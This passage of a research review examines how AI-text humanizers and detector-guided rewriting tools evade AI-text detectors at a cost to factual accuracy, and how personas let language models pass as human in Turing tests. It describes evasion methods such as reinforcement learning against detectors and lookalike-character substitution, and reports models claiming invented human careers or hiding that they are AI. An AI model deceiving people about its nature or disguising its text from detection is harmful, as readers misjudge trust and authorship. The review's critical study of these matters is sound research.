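Wang and colleagues also trained DEPO with other limits and tested it on 640 texts. With a limit of 0.80, the detector gave the rewrites an average 87% probability of being human. This fell to 71% at 0.85 and 2% at 0.90. The sudden drop could mean that evasion requires changing the meaning, but it could also happen because the 0.90 limit leaves little room to reword the text, even faithfully. Plain paraphrases averaged only 0.854, so a rewrite that has to score 0.90 must keep more of the original wording than an ordinary paraphrase does.

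The limit of 0.85 is also somewhat arbitrary. Wang and colleagues point out that it lets plain paraphrases pass and rules out the version trained only for evasion, so that version's failure partly reflects where they set the limit. The differences were much smaller when a language model rated 300 texts on a scale where 5, the top score, means approximately equivalent. The average ratings were 4.96 for plain paraphrase, 4.94 for DEPO and 4.89 for evasion only. At most 11% of the evasion-only rewrites therefore scored below 5, compared with at most 4% of the plain paraphrases.

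DEPO's success depended heavily on the detector. A second version, trained against a detector called RADAR, evaded RADAR 95% of the time but MAGE only 19%. A detector trained on reviews of scientific papers classified 41% of the original DEPO's rewrites of such reviews as human at the usual threshold. It still gave nearly all of them higher AI scores than the human reviews, so a lower threshold would have caught most of them. Wang and colleagues didn't test any current commercial detectors.

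### Ten rounds of rewriting

Xu and colleagues trained base models to turn AI paraphrases back into the human passages they came from, then used these models to rewrite 256 AI passages ten times. After each round, GPT-5-nano scored how well the result preserved the original's meaning, from 0 to 10, and two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, gave the probability that a human had written it.

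As the rounds went on, both detectors rated the passages as more human, while the meaning scores gradually fell. This happened with Llama and Qwen models of many sizes. Very small models had a worse tradeoff, but increasing size beyond about 4 billion parameters helped little.

Repeated rewriting can lose meaning even when the result doesn't score as human, so the meaning lost in the passages that did may not be due to evading detection. Xu and colleagues also had an ordinary assistant paraphrase the passages ten times. In all five examples they print, Pangram gave the final version a 0% chance of being human, though one passage had started at 100%. Two of the five meaning scores had fallen to 4.

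Zha, Min and Shanu (2025), in *PADBen*, found similar drift when they had a model paraphrase 100 human texts for ten rounds. The average embedding distance from the originals (1 minus the similarity) grew from 0.085 to 0.134. They conclude that repeated paraphrasing shifts the meaning but preserves the model's writing habits.

Ponde and colleagues' proof about repeated rewriting assumes that every step preserves the meaning. In these experiments many steps didn't.

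Some text can be made harder to detect with little loss of accuracy. After two rounds of rewriting, Pangram's rating of a passage about amputee football in Scotland had gone from 0% to 100% human, and the meaning score was still a perfect 10. The rewrite still introduced a small error. The source describes a game for people who have lost "one or both legs", while the rewrite describes players who "have had their legs amputated", which sounds like both legs.

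### The sandcastle

One of the passages is an AI-written news story about police officers in Dorset, England, who built a sandcastle of a crime scene. Before rewriting, GPTZero and Pangram both gave it a 0% chance of being human. After ten rounds both gave it 100%, and the judge gave it 9 out of 10 for meaning. Yet many details had changed:

| Detail | Original | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The police force's quoted words | "clearly inappropriate" | "appalled" and "inappropriate scene" |
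| Filming | Not mentioned | Someone filmed the officers |
| The officers' unit | Not mentioned | Rural crime team |
| What remained unclear | Who was responsible | How many officers took part |
| Earlier complaints about police | Insensitive training exercises | Insensitive treatment of victims and their families |
| When people criticized London's police | 2016 | November 2018 |

The final version scored 9, presumably because the story is still about a police force apologizing for a sandcastle. Xu and colleagues say that the model preserved the "core factual content", but an editor who relied on that score would print a wrong date and attribute to the police a word that isn't in the source. The version after the first round had far fewer changes but scored only 8.

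The wrong date wasn't needed to fool Pangram, which already gave the story a 100% chance of being human-written after two rounds, when the date was still 2016. GPTZero gave it 21% at that point, so some of the later rewriting did help against that detector, but nothing suggests that changing the year helped. The rural crime unit, by contrast, appeared in the first round and stayed in every later version.

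Xu and colleagues' other examples contain similar errors. A story about Google closing its Cloud Print service quoted the company's explanation. The first round replaced the quotation with a longer one giving a different reason, and the judge scored the result 9. An AI wrote the source, so the original quotation may have been invented too, but the rewrite is unfaithful either way.

The judge's scores did reflect worse damage. A passage on American football said that the quarterback Cam Newton had completed 296 of 432 passes. After ten rounds of rewriting, it said he had attempted 29,732 passes and become head coach, and the judge scored it 3. Both detectors had rated the original 100% human, so rewriting did not make it harder to detect. The source was also inconsistent, giving Newton's completion rate as 67.9% when 296 out of 432 is 68.5%.

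Rewriting can change who seems to be speaking. The source about amputee football tells readers to contact the Scottish association if they want to join a team, but the final version invites them to sign up to "one of our teams", as though the association had written it. This is a small failure to be honest about who wrote the text. Nobody asked the model to make this change, and the judge still gave the text 9.

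### Why a high score can't certify the facts

Similarity scores average over a whole text, so a factual error that changes only one word barely lowers them. Suppose BERTScore gives 1 for each unchanged word, 0.9 for a good synonym and 0.8 for a wrong year. If a rewrite of a 150-word text gets one year wrong, the score falls by about 0.001. Replacing 30 words with good synonyms lowers it by 0.02, fifteen times as much, even though every statement keeps its meaning.

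Wang and colleagues swapped "adults" and "children" in a sentence that described a vaccine as effective in adults but ineffective in children. This reversed the meaning, but the new sentence still had a BERTScore of 0.934 and an embedding similarity of 0.994. It would easily pass their limit of 0.85, and it scores higher than their average plain paraphrase. Scores for one sentence and for whole passages aren't strictly comparable, but the example shows that the limit doesn't rule out reversed meanings.

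They tested 143 such changes. On average, BERTScore fell by 8.9% and embedding similarity by 3.9%. When the change swapped who did what to whom, embedding similarity fell by only 0.5%. BERTScore is better than embedding similarity at detecting such changes, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully measure whether two texts mean the same thing.

The scores can also rank a rewrite that gets a fact wrong above one that gets it right. In one source text from the same paper, the rower Emma Twigg crowdfunded her way to the Rio Olympics. The plain paraphrase says that she "funded her own trip", which is nearly the opposite, but has a BERTScore of 0.912. DEPO's version says that she "financed her trip" and scores 0.890. The version trained only for evasion correctly says that she "raised funds" but scores 0.834, though it is clumsier elsewhere.

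A low BERTScore doesn't prove that the meaning has changed, either. One evasion method replaces letters with characters that look almost the same. In Wang and colleagues' test, its texts had an average BERTScore of 0.34, but the judge rated them 4.62 out of 5 for meaning.

The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) describes the same problem with detectors that look a text up in a database of everything a model has written. Five rounds of paraphrasing reduced their accuracy by 75%. The survey says it is unclear whether the paraphrases had lost the original meaning or the detectors had failed to recognize it.

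*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), an early study, tried to solve this by using human paraphrases as a standard. It introduced DIPPER, a paraphrasing model that reduced one detector's accuracy from 70% to 5%. Between 88% and 99% of DIPPER's paraphrases had a higher similarity score than the median human paraphrase. This is good evidence that DIPPER didn't change meaning more than human paraphrasers usually do. But a person who rewords a text thoroughly and correctly would also get a low score, so the standard doesn't measure how many facts survived.

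A good mark from a language-model judge may also allow for errors. Cheng and colleagues report that 87% of their detector-guided rewrites got 4 or 5 out of 5. Wang and colleagues, who followed the same rating method, define a 4 as a text in which minor factual details differ, so the 87% could include rewrites with a wrong date.

A rewrite can get a 5, the top score, and still state a claim more confidently than its source. One of Cheng and colleagues' sources says that near misses in medical care were "linked to" social and clinical factors. The guided rewrite says that the factors were "contributing to" them, which turns a correlation into a cause. Another source introduces a claim about addiction with "It has been suggested", and the rewrite attributes it to "scientific discoveries". GPT-4o gave both rewrites a 5. Two sentences don't show how often this happens.

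### Different ways of using the detector

Cheng and colleagues' own method lets a detector choose among the likely next words as the paraphrase is being written. They compared it with one, two and three rounds of ordinary paraphrasing by the same model. The guided version in this table used OpenAI's RoBERTa-Large detector as its guide, and the table shows how well it evaded two others:

| Rewriting | GPT-4o's rating, out of 5 | AI texts caught by MAGE | AI texts caught by Fast-DetectGPT |
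|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77% | 32% |
| One plain paraphrase | 4.75 | 62% | 33% |
| Two rounds | 4.47 | 61% | 28% |
| Three rounds | 4.26 | 59% | 28% |
| One guided paraphrase | 4.48 | 14% | 0.3% |

All detection rates are at a false-positive rate of 1%. Two extra rounds of ordinary paraphrasing lowered the rating by half a point and barely affected detection. The guided paraphrase lowered the rating about half as much and evaded both detectors far more often. How much fidelity a rewrite loses therefore depends greatly on how it evades detection.

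With guidance, the rating still fell from 4.75 to 4.48. Cheng and colleagues call the difference statistically insignificant because the error bars overlap. But the margins in their results are standard deviations, which describe how much individual ratings vary, not how uncertain the averages are. Each average is based on at least 100 texts, so a difference of this size is probably real.

Other systems train the rewriting model on the detector's score. In *AuthorMist*, David and Gervais (2025) trained six versions of a small model, each against a different detector. On 300 news summaries, the rewrites' median embedding similarity to the originals was above 0.94 for every version. They also noticed that rewrites occasionally changed the meaning subtly, more often in technical text.

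Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), in *StealthRL*, trained a model against two detectors at once, with a reward that gave far more weight to evasion than to meaning. They then compared it with earlier methods on the same 14,656 AI texts, so these figures are easier to compare than results from separate papers:

| Rewriting | AI texts caught, average of four detectors | Embedding similarity | Two-way entailment | Judge's rating for meaning, out of 5 |
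|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 1.00 | 0.99 | – |
| Plain paraphrase | 28% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 4.06 |
| Adversarial paraphrasing | 22% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 4.02 |
| AuthorMist | 20% | 0.96 | 0.83 | 3.70 |
| StealthRL | 2% | 0.90 | 0.32 | 2.64 |

The detection rates are again at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the judge rated a sample of 500 texts per method. Ranganath and Ramesh used a simpler version of adversarial paraphrasing that writes four complete paraphrases and uses a detector to choose one.

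StealthRL's rewrites scored only a third as high on entailment as plain paraphrases, although their embedding similarity of 0.90 looks like a modest loss. The entailment model can evidently handle texts of this length, because plain paraphrases scored 0.97. StealthRL's rewrites must therefore often leave something out, add something or contradict the source. The score doesn't show which, or how many false statements there were.

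Adversarial paraphrasing and AuthorMist evaded the detectors about equally well, but AuthorMist lost much more of the text's meaning. Because these are different tools, the comparison doesn't show how much of AuthorMist's loss was due to evasion. It does show that a tool can roughly match AuthorMist's detection rate while losing almost no more meaning than a plain paraphrase does.

StealthRL's rewrites are also easier to detect than its near-total evasion suggests. The AUROC was 0.06 for Binoculars and 0.09 for Fast-DetectGPT, so reversing their scores would again separate the rewrites from human text, with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.91. When Xu and colleagues tested StealthRL against GPTZero and Pangram, it failed to achieve a useful balance between evading detection and preserving meaning against either detector.

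Scores from different papers can't be reliably ranked together. StealthRL had a BERTScore of 0.87 in its developers' test but 0.61 in Wang and colleagues' test, although both used texts from the MAGE collection. One possible reason is that BERTScore depends on which language model compares the tokens.

In *GradEscape*, Meng, Fan and colleagues (2025) give some of the clearest evidence of a tradeoff within a single system. They varied how closely their rewriting model had to follow the source. As evasion increased, word overlap and embedding similarity fell roughly linearly, while two readability measures showed no clear pattern. But any rewording lowers word overlap, even when it preserves the meaning, and embedding similarity is a weak check on facts, so these results mostly show that heavier rewriting evades detection better.

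GradEscape had to change only a few words in one set of news stories, but it had to change answers to questions much more heavily. Against two commercial detectors, Sapling and Scribbr, it evaded detection for 45% to 79% of the texts, with average embedding similarities from 0.91 to 0.97.

*TH-Bench* (2025) tested six evasion methods against 13 detectors on text from 11 language models. No method did best on all three of evasion, text quality and computing overhead, which *TH-Bench* describes as a tradeoff. But a method could fall short of being best on all three just because it was slow.

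### Testing the content with questions

Asking questions about a paraphrased text is a better way to check whether its information survived. Sadasivan and colleagues gave repeatedly paraphrased texts to a program that answers questions from a passage. If the program still answered correctly, the paraphrase had kept the relevant information. They also asked people to rate how well paraphrases by DIPPER preserved the content. The raters gave 70% of them one of the top two marks and called another 23% "somewhat equivalent". Sadasivan and colleagues conclude that repeated paraphrasing can defeat detectors with only slight damage to the text.

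By a stricter standard, the damage is greater, because about three in ten paraphrases scored below the top two marks. On the scale Wang and colleagues later used, "somewhat equivalent" means that important details differ.

Question answering would have caught some of the errors in the sandcastle story. Asked when people had criticized London's police, the program would have answered "November 2018" instead of "2016". But questions written from the original would probably not reveal that the rewrite had invented the filming, since the original doesn't mention it. A full test would also need questions written from the rewrite, to check whether the original supports the answers. The program might also answer questions about widely known facts from memory, which would hide that the rewrite had lost them.

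Some audits of commercial humanizers count how many checkable details survive the rewrite. This method is simpler and directly catches changed dates and quotations, but it would miss the swap of adults and children in the vaccine sentence, because the swap keeps every word and changes only the order.

Neither test can show whether the source text was accurate. One of Ranganath and Ramesh's source texts says that a car's electricity goes into the battery and then to the alternator, where it generates voltage. That is backwards, because the alternator generates the electricity that charges the battery. StealthRL's rewrite kept the mistake, so it was faithful to the source on this point but inaccurate.

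## Experiments with personas and deliberate errors

When a model writes as a human persona, there is usually no source text to compare the output with, as there is for a rewrite, so experiments on personas mostly measure whether the output passes as human. How much a persona reduces accuracy depends on what it leads the model to write.

### Passing as human in conversation

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) describe in full the experiment in which a persona raised GPT-4.5's success rate from 36% to 73%. They recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator used a split screen to message two witnesses, another participant and an AI system. The AI's replies arrived after a short delay that grew with the length of the messages,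 as a person's would.

With or without the persona, the instructions told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona added a character, a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The interrogators mistook the AI for the human this often:

| AI witness | Students | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 69% | 76% |
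| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with the persona | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without it | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak imitation. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, but interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human more often than the real people it was paired with. Jones and Bergen suggest that interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of a person and an AI, and that a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude.

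The persona had done best of five in an earlier trial, so a typical persona would probably help less. But it still worked when Jones and Bergen extended the time limit from 5 to 15 minutes. Interrogators judged GPT-5 with the same persona to be the human 59% of the time, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a similar test in Finnish. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, because models have much less Finnish than English to learn from and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. In 36 games, 17 judges correctly identified the human, 16 chose the AI and 3 were undecided. That is too few games to rule out that judges are right about two-thirds of the time. The model also had a small advantage, because it was instructed to match the length of the human's answer.

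In the American test, people had to write the persona. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. Segersven and Henttonen instead described their experiment to the model and asked it to suggest instructions for a credible imitator. Without being told to include errors, it suggested an ordinary Finnish adult who sometimes forgets details, dodges questions and is a little inconsistent, and who claims to be human if asked.

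Two other recent experiments are too small to add much. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* describes a 2026 experiment in which 17 people and 19 language models held group discussions and judged which of the others were human. Participants sometimes mistook models for people. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to imitate one co-author, using ten years of that person's messages. Interrogators who knew the co-author chose the system over a friend imitating the same person in 7 of 10 rounds. They chose the real co-author over the system in 13 of 20, but either result could easily be due to chance.

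### Spelling slips, feigned ignorance and invented lives

A spelling mistake usually doesn't make a sentence less accurate. "The bridge opend in 1890" is as accurate as the correctly spelled version. Mistakes and slang also seem to help AI text pass as human. When Jones and Bergen asked interrogators to explain their verdicts, linguistic style was the most common kind of reason (27%), including remarks that a witness had made a typo.

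In the Finnish test, judges treated colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 assessments. Only 2 were correct and 15 were wrong, mostly because the AI had written the colloquial reply. One judge cited a missing comma and a casual verb form as evidence. Errors of this kind do no harm unless they affect a name or a number. An ordinary slip such as typing 1980 for 1890 gives a false date.

Feigning ignorance does more harm to accuracy or honesty. Suppose an interrogator asks ten factual questions, of which a typical person can answer four and the model all ten. To look typical, the model has to fail on six. If it gives wrong answers to those six, its accuracy falls from 100% to 40%. If it says "no idea" instead, everything it says about the world is true, but it falsely claims six times not to know the answer, which also makes its stated confidence badly calibrated.

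How often a model has to feign ignorance or make deliberate mistakes depends on what people ask. Turing imagined an interrogator who sets arithmetic and chess problems, but only 12% of Jones and Bergen's games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Verdicts that cited a witness's lack of knowledge tended to be accurate, which suggests that the models feigned ignorance less often or less convincingly than the human witnesses showed real ignorance. Bergen nevertheless attributes the models' success to humanlike mistakes. Jones and Bergen have released the transcripts, so someone could count how many of those mistakes were factual.

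Made-up personal details are harder to avoid. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games, asking about topics such as the witness's job or day, and in 19% they asked directly whether the witness was human. A model has no job or weekend plans, so it has to make them up unless it dodges the question or jokes. One Finnish judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves, and any straightforward answer from an AI implies a childhood it never had.

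In conversation, a human persona makes it almost unavoidable that the model will say some false things about itself, even if it gets every date right. An encyclopedia article contains no autobiography, so the persona needn't add any falsehoods there. It could still change how well the model answers factual questions, for example if the model gave worse answers when playing a novice than when playing an expert. To measure that, an experimenter would have to ask the same questions with and without the persona and check the answers.

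### Imitating users of social media

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) tested personas in writing, using a trained classifier to distinguish AI text from human text. They had nine openly available models write one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit's politics forum. Each model had to imitate a particular user whose actual reply the researchers had. When the model got only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time.

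Compared with a plain request for a reply, the description left detectability about the same and made some models slightly easier to detect. Ten examples of the user's earlier replies worked better, lowering the classifier's accuracy by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points. Relevant older posts by the same user lowered it by another 2 to 10 points. Base models were generally the hardest to detect, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

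Two differences between the studies may explain why this seems inconsistent with GPT-4.5's results, where a persona doubled the success rate. Jones and Bergen's judges were people, who can easily miss a cue such as average word length that a trained classifier detects. Jones and Bergen also selected their persona for seeming human, whereas Pagan and colleagues' descriptions had to fit particular users.

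The hardest replies to detect were also less similar to what the users had actually written. The median embedding similarity fell from 0.34 with the description alone to 0.28 with the models' least detectable configurations on Bluesky, from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit, and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X. Pagan and colleagues see this as a tradeoff between sounding human and saying what humans say. This may be because examples of a user's posts on other subjects pull the reply off topic.

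The scores measure how closely a model's reply matches a person's, not whether it is true. If a user answered a post with a false rumor, a model that repeated the rumor would score higher than one that said something true. Two people would also reply differently to the same post. Even the higher scores are low, so the models mostly didn't say what the users had said.

Pagan and colleagues then had each model write 20 replies to every post and chose one of them in two different ways. One method picked the reply closest in meaning to the user's own, and the other picked the reply that a second classifier thought most likely to pass as human. The median similarities were:

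| Replies | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the user, no selection | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Closest in meaning of 20 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Most human-looking of 20 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The two methods chose the same reply only about 5% to 10% of the time. This overlap suggests that sounding human and matching the user's meaning are almost unrelated. With 20 replies to choose from, two unrelated methods would choose the same one 5% of the time, and methods that favored opposite kinds of replies would do so even less often. Pagan and colleagues instead conclude that the two goals compete and that a single reply can rarely do well on both.

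The other results fit this reading. Choosing the most human-looking reply typically lowered the first classifier's accuracy by 5 to 10 points, while similarity stayed about the same as without selection. Choosing the reply closest in meaning to the user's real reply didn't generally make replies easier to detect. But nobody could use that method to write a new reply, because it needs the real one for comparison.

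Selecting human-looking replies might affect calibration. The second classifier's cues included the number of hedging words. Selecting replies that hedge as much as a human would, regardless of how sure the model is, could make the model's stated confidence less informative. Pagan and colleagues didn't measure this.

### Writing for a five-year-old

In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) had a small model, Mistral-7B, write on 100 topics in three ways: simply enough for a five-year-old, neutrally, and at the level of a PhD. They call these personas, although the first describes the reader more than the writer. A detector based on the language model RoBERTa caught 98.8% of the texts for a five-year-old and all the others.

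This is weak evidence that personas fail, because the detector labeled almost everything as AI. At the same threshold, it also flagged 76.3% of a set of human-written scientific abstracts. When Creanga and Dinu raised the threshold until it flagged none of these abstracts, it detected only 1.2% of machine texts.

One text in a child's persona that escaped detection was about the food chain. It repeats a single pattern, with lines such as "The grass gets eaten by the bunny", followed by the fox that eats the bunny. These lines are true but leave out a lot, so a reader learns less from them than from a fuller explanation. The simple style that evaded the detector didn't require any false statements.

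### Does the model admit to being an AI?

Readers who can talk to a model don't need a detector if it will tell them what it is. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested 16 openly available models in four professional roles and two neutral conditions. Each conversation had four questions about the model's knowledge and its limits, beginning with how it had acquired its expertise. None of them asked outright whether it was an AI. Another language model then judged whether each answer acknowledged this, directly or indirectly:

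| Role | Answers that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| None | 99.8% |
| Financial advisor | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

When models played a neurosurgeon, only 3.8% of their answers to the first question acknowledged being an AI. In one conversation, the model described attending medical school, completing a six-year residency and performing thousands of operations. The role thus made the models less accurate about themselves, but Diep didn't test whether it affected their medical knowledge. An answer counted as an acknowledgment even if the rest of it kept up the fictional career, so some of the acknowledgments in the table could still mislead.

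The wording of the roles probably matters as much as the profession. Diep's neurosurgeon role had 25 years of experience at top medical centers, while the financial advisor role had only helped hundreds of clients. Average rates across the professional roles also varied widely by model, from 2.8% to 74.2%, and larger models weren't reliably more open.

The models could often tell the truth without giving up the role. In a second experiment with the neurosurgeon persona, an instruction to answer honestly if asked about its true nature raised the rate of honest answers from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritize honesty raised it only to 26.2%. Telling the model that it was role-playing lowered the rate to 12.4%.

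The UK government benchmark *RealityTest* (2026) measures how often models say they are AIs when asked directly. The researchers asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI. They then put the direct questions from this collection to 17 text models in roles such as a bank's customer-service agent or an AI companion, with no instructions about disclosure. Claude Haiku 4.5 said it was an AI 92% of the time, GPT-5.1 86%, Claude Opus 4.6 66% and GPT-4o 13%. The lowest rate among the 17 models was 8%.

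The benchmark counts evasive answers separately from claims to be human, so a low disclosure rate doesn't mean that a model lied in all the other cases. The wording of the question explained more of the variation (26%) than the choice of model (18%). Models said they were AI less often in roles that involved deceiving the user, such as a financial scam, than in customer service.

The researchers then varied the instructions for the three best text models and the three best speech models. These models disclosed that they were AI in 75% to 91% of conversations when given no role, 52% to 78% when given a role, and 3% to 27% when instructed never to say so. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from close to 90% to below 5%. A model's honesty about being AI therefore depends heavily on whoever writes its instructions.

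Only 31% of the responses in *RealityTest* asked directly whether the other party was an AI, while 18% asked about the other party's life, such as whether they were married. Direct questions were less common in dating scenarios, probably because they could offend a real match. Someone who asks a chatbot whether it is married and gets a plausible answer may be misled, even if that chatbot would have admitted to being an AI if asked.

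### Can a text deceive if every statement in it is true?

Jones and Bergen say the Turing test directly measures a model's ability to deceive people into believing it is a real person. In UC San Diego's article, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". But a model can create this belief without stating anything false. In their experiment, for example, the delay before the AI's replies made it look like a person typing.

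The false belief can do harm by itself, because people use their idea of the author to decide how far to trust a text. Diep argues that experience treating patients gives a different reason to believe medical advice than learning from text does. A reader who mistakes a chatbot for a doctor misjudges how well supported the advice is, even if it is correct. The belief can also harm a lonely person who writes to a chatbot every evening for months, thinking that someone looks forward to the letters, and making the replies more accurate wouldn't fix that.

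One reply is that role-play can make a machine seem human without deceiving anyone. An actor who plays a surgeon isn't lying to the audience, and Turing-test interrogators know that one of their witnesses is a machine posing as a human. *RealityTest* similarly distinguishes people who knowingly use an AI companion from the targets of a scam.

This defense depends on what the reader knows. Diep told the models that they were role-playing, but a patient who saw only the answers could not tell. *RealityTest* adds that people may become less aware of the fiction during a long relationship with a companion, even if they agreed to it at the start. A model that stays in role until someone sincerely asks would avoid much of this problem. Diep's second experiment suggests that this is feasible, though not yet reliable.

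Undisclosed drafting is a harder case. Politicians read out speeches that other people wrote, and managers sign letters their assistants drafted. Few people feel deceived, because they take a signature mainly to mean that the signer stands behind the contents. Suppose a manager has an AI draft a notice about holiday opening hours, then checks and signs it. Her staff may wrongly assume she wrote it herself, but they are right that she vouches for the hours, and who chose the words makes no difference to what they do.

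The same defense doesn't cover a message the supposed sender has never read. Wellyanto and colleagues imagine an assistant that answers emails as its owner would, without the recipients noticing. The owner has agreed to this but the recipients haven't, and they would be wrong to think the owner stands behind each reply. The defense also fails when the writing is meant to be evidence about the writer. An essay is supposed to show what a student can do, and a letter of condolence is supposed to show that somebody took the time to write it.

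A stricter critic could object that writers are poor judges of which false beliefs matter to their readers. If the manager is sure nobody would mind, she could mention the AI with almost no downside. If she would rather not mention it, she may suspect that somebody would mind. Disguising the notice from detectors would go further than staying silent, since readers who do care couldn't check whether she used AI.

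## Audits of commercial humanizers

Commercial humanizers are usually closed products, so researchers can't retrain them or change how they sample words, but they can compare their input and output. Public leaderboards do this every month, scoring how well each tool evades detectors and how similar its rewrites are to their sources. However, similarity scores can stay high even when a rewrite changes a date or a name.

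*Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) counted the dates and names instead. (Other researchers named Wang led the separate teams behind HUMPA and DEPO.) The paper used material from the AI Humanizer Benchmark, a leaderboard that ran 33 AI-written texts through 11 commercial tools in October 2026 and published all 363 rewrites, along with scores from seven commercial detectors. The texts included essays, blog posts, marketing copy, business emails and news articles.

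### How the checker works

Wang and colleagues' program finds three kinds of detail in the source and checks whether each detail appears in the rewrite. It compares numbers and dates by value, so "$1.9 billion" matches "1,900 million". A person's name matches if at least the surname is still there. A quotation of three or more words must reappear word for word, apart from capitals and punctuation. The program counts any missing or different detail as altered.

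Suppose a source says that a bridge cost "nearly £3 million" and that Ann Reid, a local historian, calls it "a monument to patience". A rewrite drops "nearly" and changes the quotation to "a monument to being patient". The checker would count the number and the name as kept and the quotation as altered. It would miss the dropped "nearly" because its rules don't cover hedges.

No human tested the checker. The AI assistant that wrote it labeled 40 pairs of texts and agreed with all 33 alterations that the checker had flagged, but it was judging its own program. OpenAI's Codex, a different AI system, then reviewed 20 pairs. It agreed with 26 of the 31 flagged alterations, so perhaps one flag in six is a false alarm, and it found two alterations that the checker had missed. Two of the five disagreements were over exact conversions, such as "two decades" to "twenty years", which the rules treat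 as alterations even though the meaning is the same.

### What the tools changed

Only 20 of the 33 texts contained a detail that the checker could test. Each of the 11 tools altered at least one detail in 35% to 65% of those texts. In the September round, which used different texts, the range was 19% to 50%.

A text counts as altered if even one detail changes, so these figures make the tools look worse than a count of individual details does. A tool that kept each detail 95% of the time would alter at least one detail in 23% of texts with five details and 40% of texts with ten. The 20 texts contained 94 details. The most accurate tool altered 14 of them, and the least accurate altered 36.

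Wang and colleagues also tested an open model with 12 billion parameters, built for humanizing, on other texts. They took 92 passages written by US federal agencies, such as Federal Reserve speeches, had AI models rewrite them in a stereotypical AI style, and humanized the results. The ranges here cover the 11 commercial tools and four versions of the open model:

| Kind of detail | Altered by the commercial tools | Altered by the open model |
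|---|---|---|
| Numbers and dates | 2 to 13 of 56 | 5 to 7 of 247 |
| Names | 0 to 8 of 23 | 1 to 4 of 378 |
| Quotations | 11 to 15 of 15 | 12 to 14 of 18 |

Quotations did worst everywhere, but many of them weren't anybody's actual words. In the commercial test, only six of the 15 quotations were statements by named people, all in two news articles. Rewording a statement like these makes an accurate quotation false. The others included sample lines for asking a manager for a promotion, which can be reworded without harm, and placeholder achievements in a cover-letter template.

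Even with quotations excluded, 11% to 58% of texts contained an alteration, depending on the tool, and the share was above 20% for 10 of the 11 tools.

The open model kept at least 97% of the numbers and about 99% of the names. It reworded most of the quotations, although it was instructed to leave them unchanged, and 13 of these 18 were statements by named people. Nobody ran the commercial tools on the federal texts, so the table can't show that the open model preserves details better than they do. It does show that a humanizer can rewrite text full of figures and lose very few of them.

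### Do the tools that evade better do more damage?

To test for a tradeoff, Wang and colleagues ranked the 11 tools by the share of details they kept and by how human the seven detectors rated their rewrites. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.46, where −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other. The 95% interval ran from −0.65 to 0.08. The researchers had decided in advance to accept that there was a tradeoff only if the correlation was −0.5 or stronger and the interval excluded zero. The result met neither condition.

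The interval is also too narrow for a claim about humanizers in general. Wang and colleagues calculated it by repeatedly drawing a new random selection of source texts while keeping the same 11 tools, so it leaves out the uncertainty that comes from which tools were on the leaderboard. If evasion and damage were unrelated, 11 tools would still produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 15% of the time.

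A few tools strongly influence the result. Based on the published counts, leaving out StealthGPT would strengthen the correlation to about −0.7, while leaving out the two tools that were worst at evading detection would weaken it to about −0.2.

Four of the 11 tools illustrate why the correlation settles so little:

| Tool | Average probability of being human, from seven detectors | Texts with an altered detail | Texts with an altered number or name |
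|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 65% | 47% |
| 2 | 77% | 35% | 11% |
| 3 | 60% | 55% | 53% |
| 4 | 87% | 35% | 21% |

Tools 1 and 2 evaded the detectors about equally well, but tool 1 altered details in nearly twice as many texts, so many of its alterations were probably unnecessary for evading these detectors. Tool 4 evaded the detectors better than tool 3 and altered details in fewer texts, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a simple tradeoff between evasion and accuracy.

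Tool 2 could still have a tradeoff, but finding it would require comparing the tool's gentler and more aggressive settings, and the audit includes only one version of each tool. The audit also has no ordinary paraphrases of the same texts, so it can't show how much of the damage comes from rewording alone.

The two tools that were worst at evading detection had average human probabilities of 13% and 18%, yet they altered details in 55% and 45% of the texts, so damaging a text doesn't guarantee that it will pass as human. But most of their alterations were to quotations. They changed only five and four of the 56 numbers, fewer than most of the tools that evaded detection better, as we would expect if there were a tradeoff between evasion and accuracy.

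With 20 texts per tool, each text changes its rate by five percentage points. Even the gap between 35% and 65% is uncertain, because the 95% intervals for those rates (18% to 57% and 43% to 82%) overlap.

The open model's four versions differ in how much the developer compressed them, not in how aggressively they rewrite. The least compressed version kept 97.2% of details and evaded four detectors an average of 73% of the time, while the most compressed kept 96.4% and evaded them 74% of the time. These differences are too small to reveal much about a tradeoff between accuracy and evasion.

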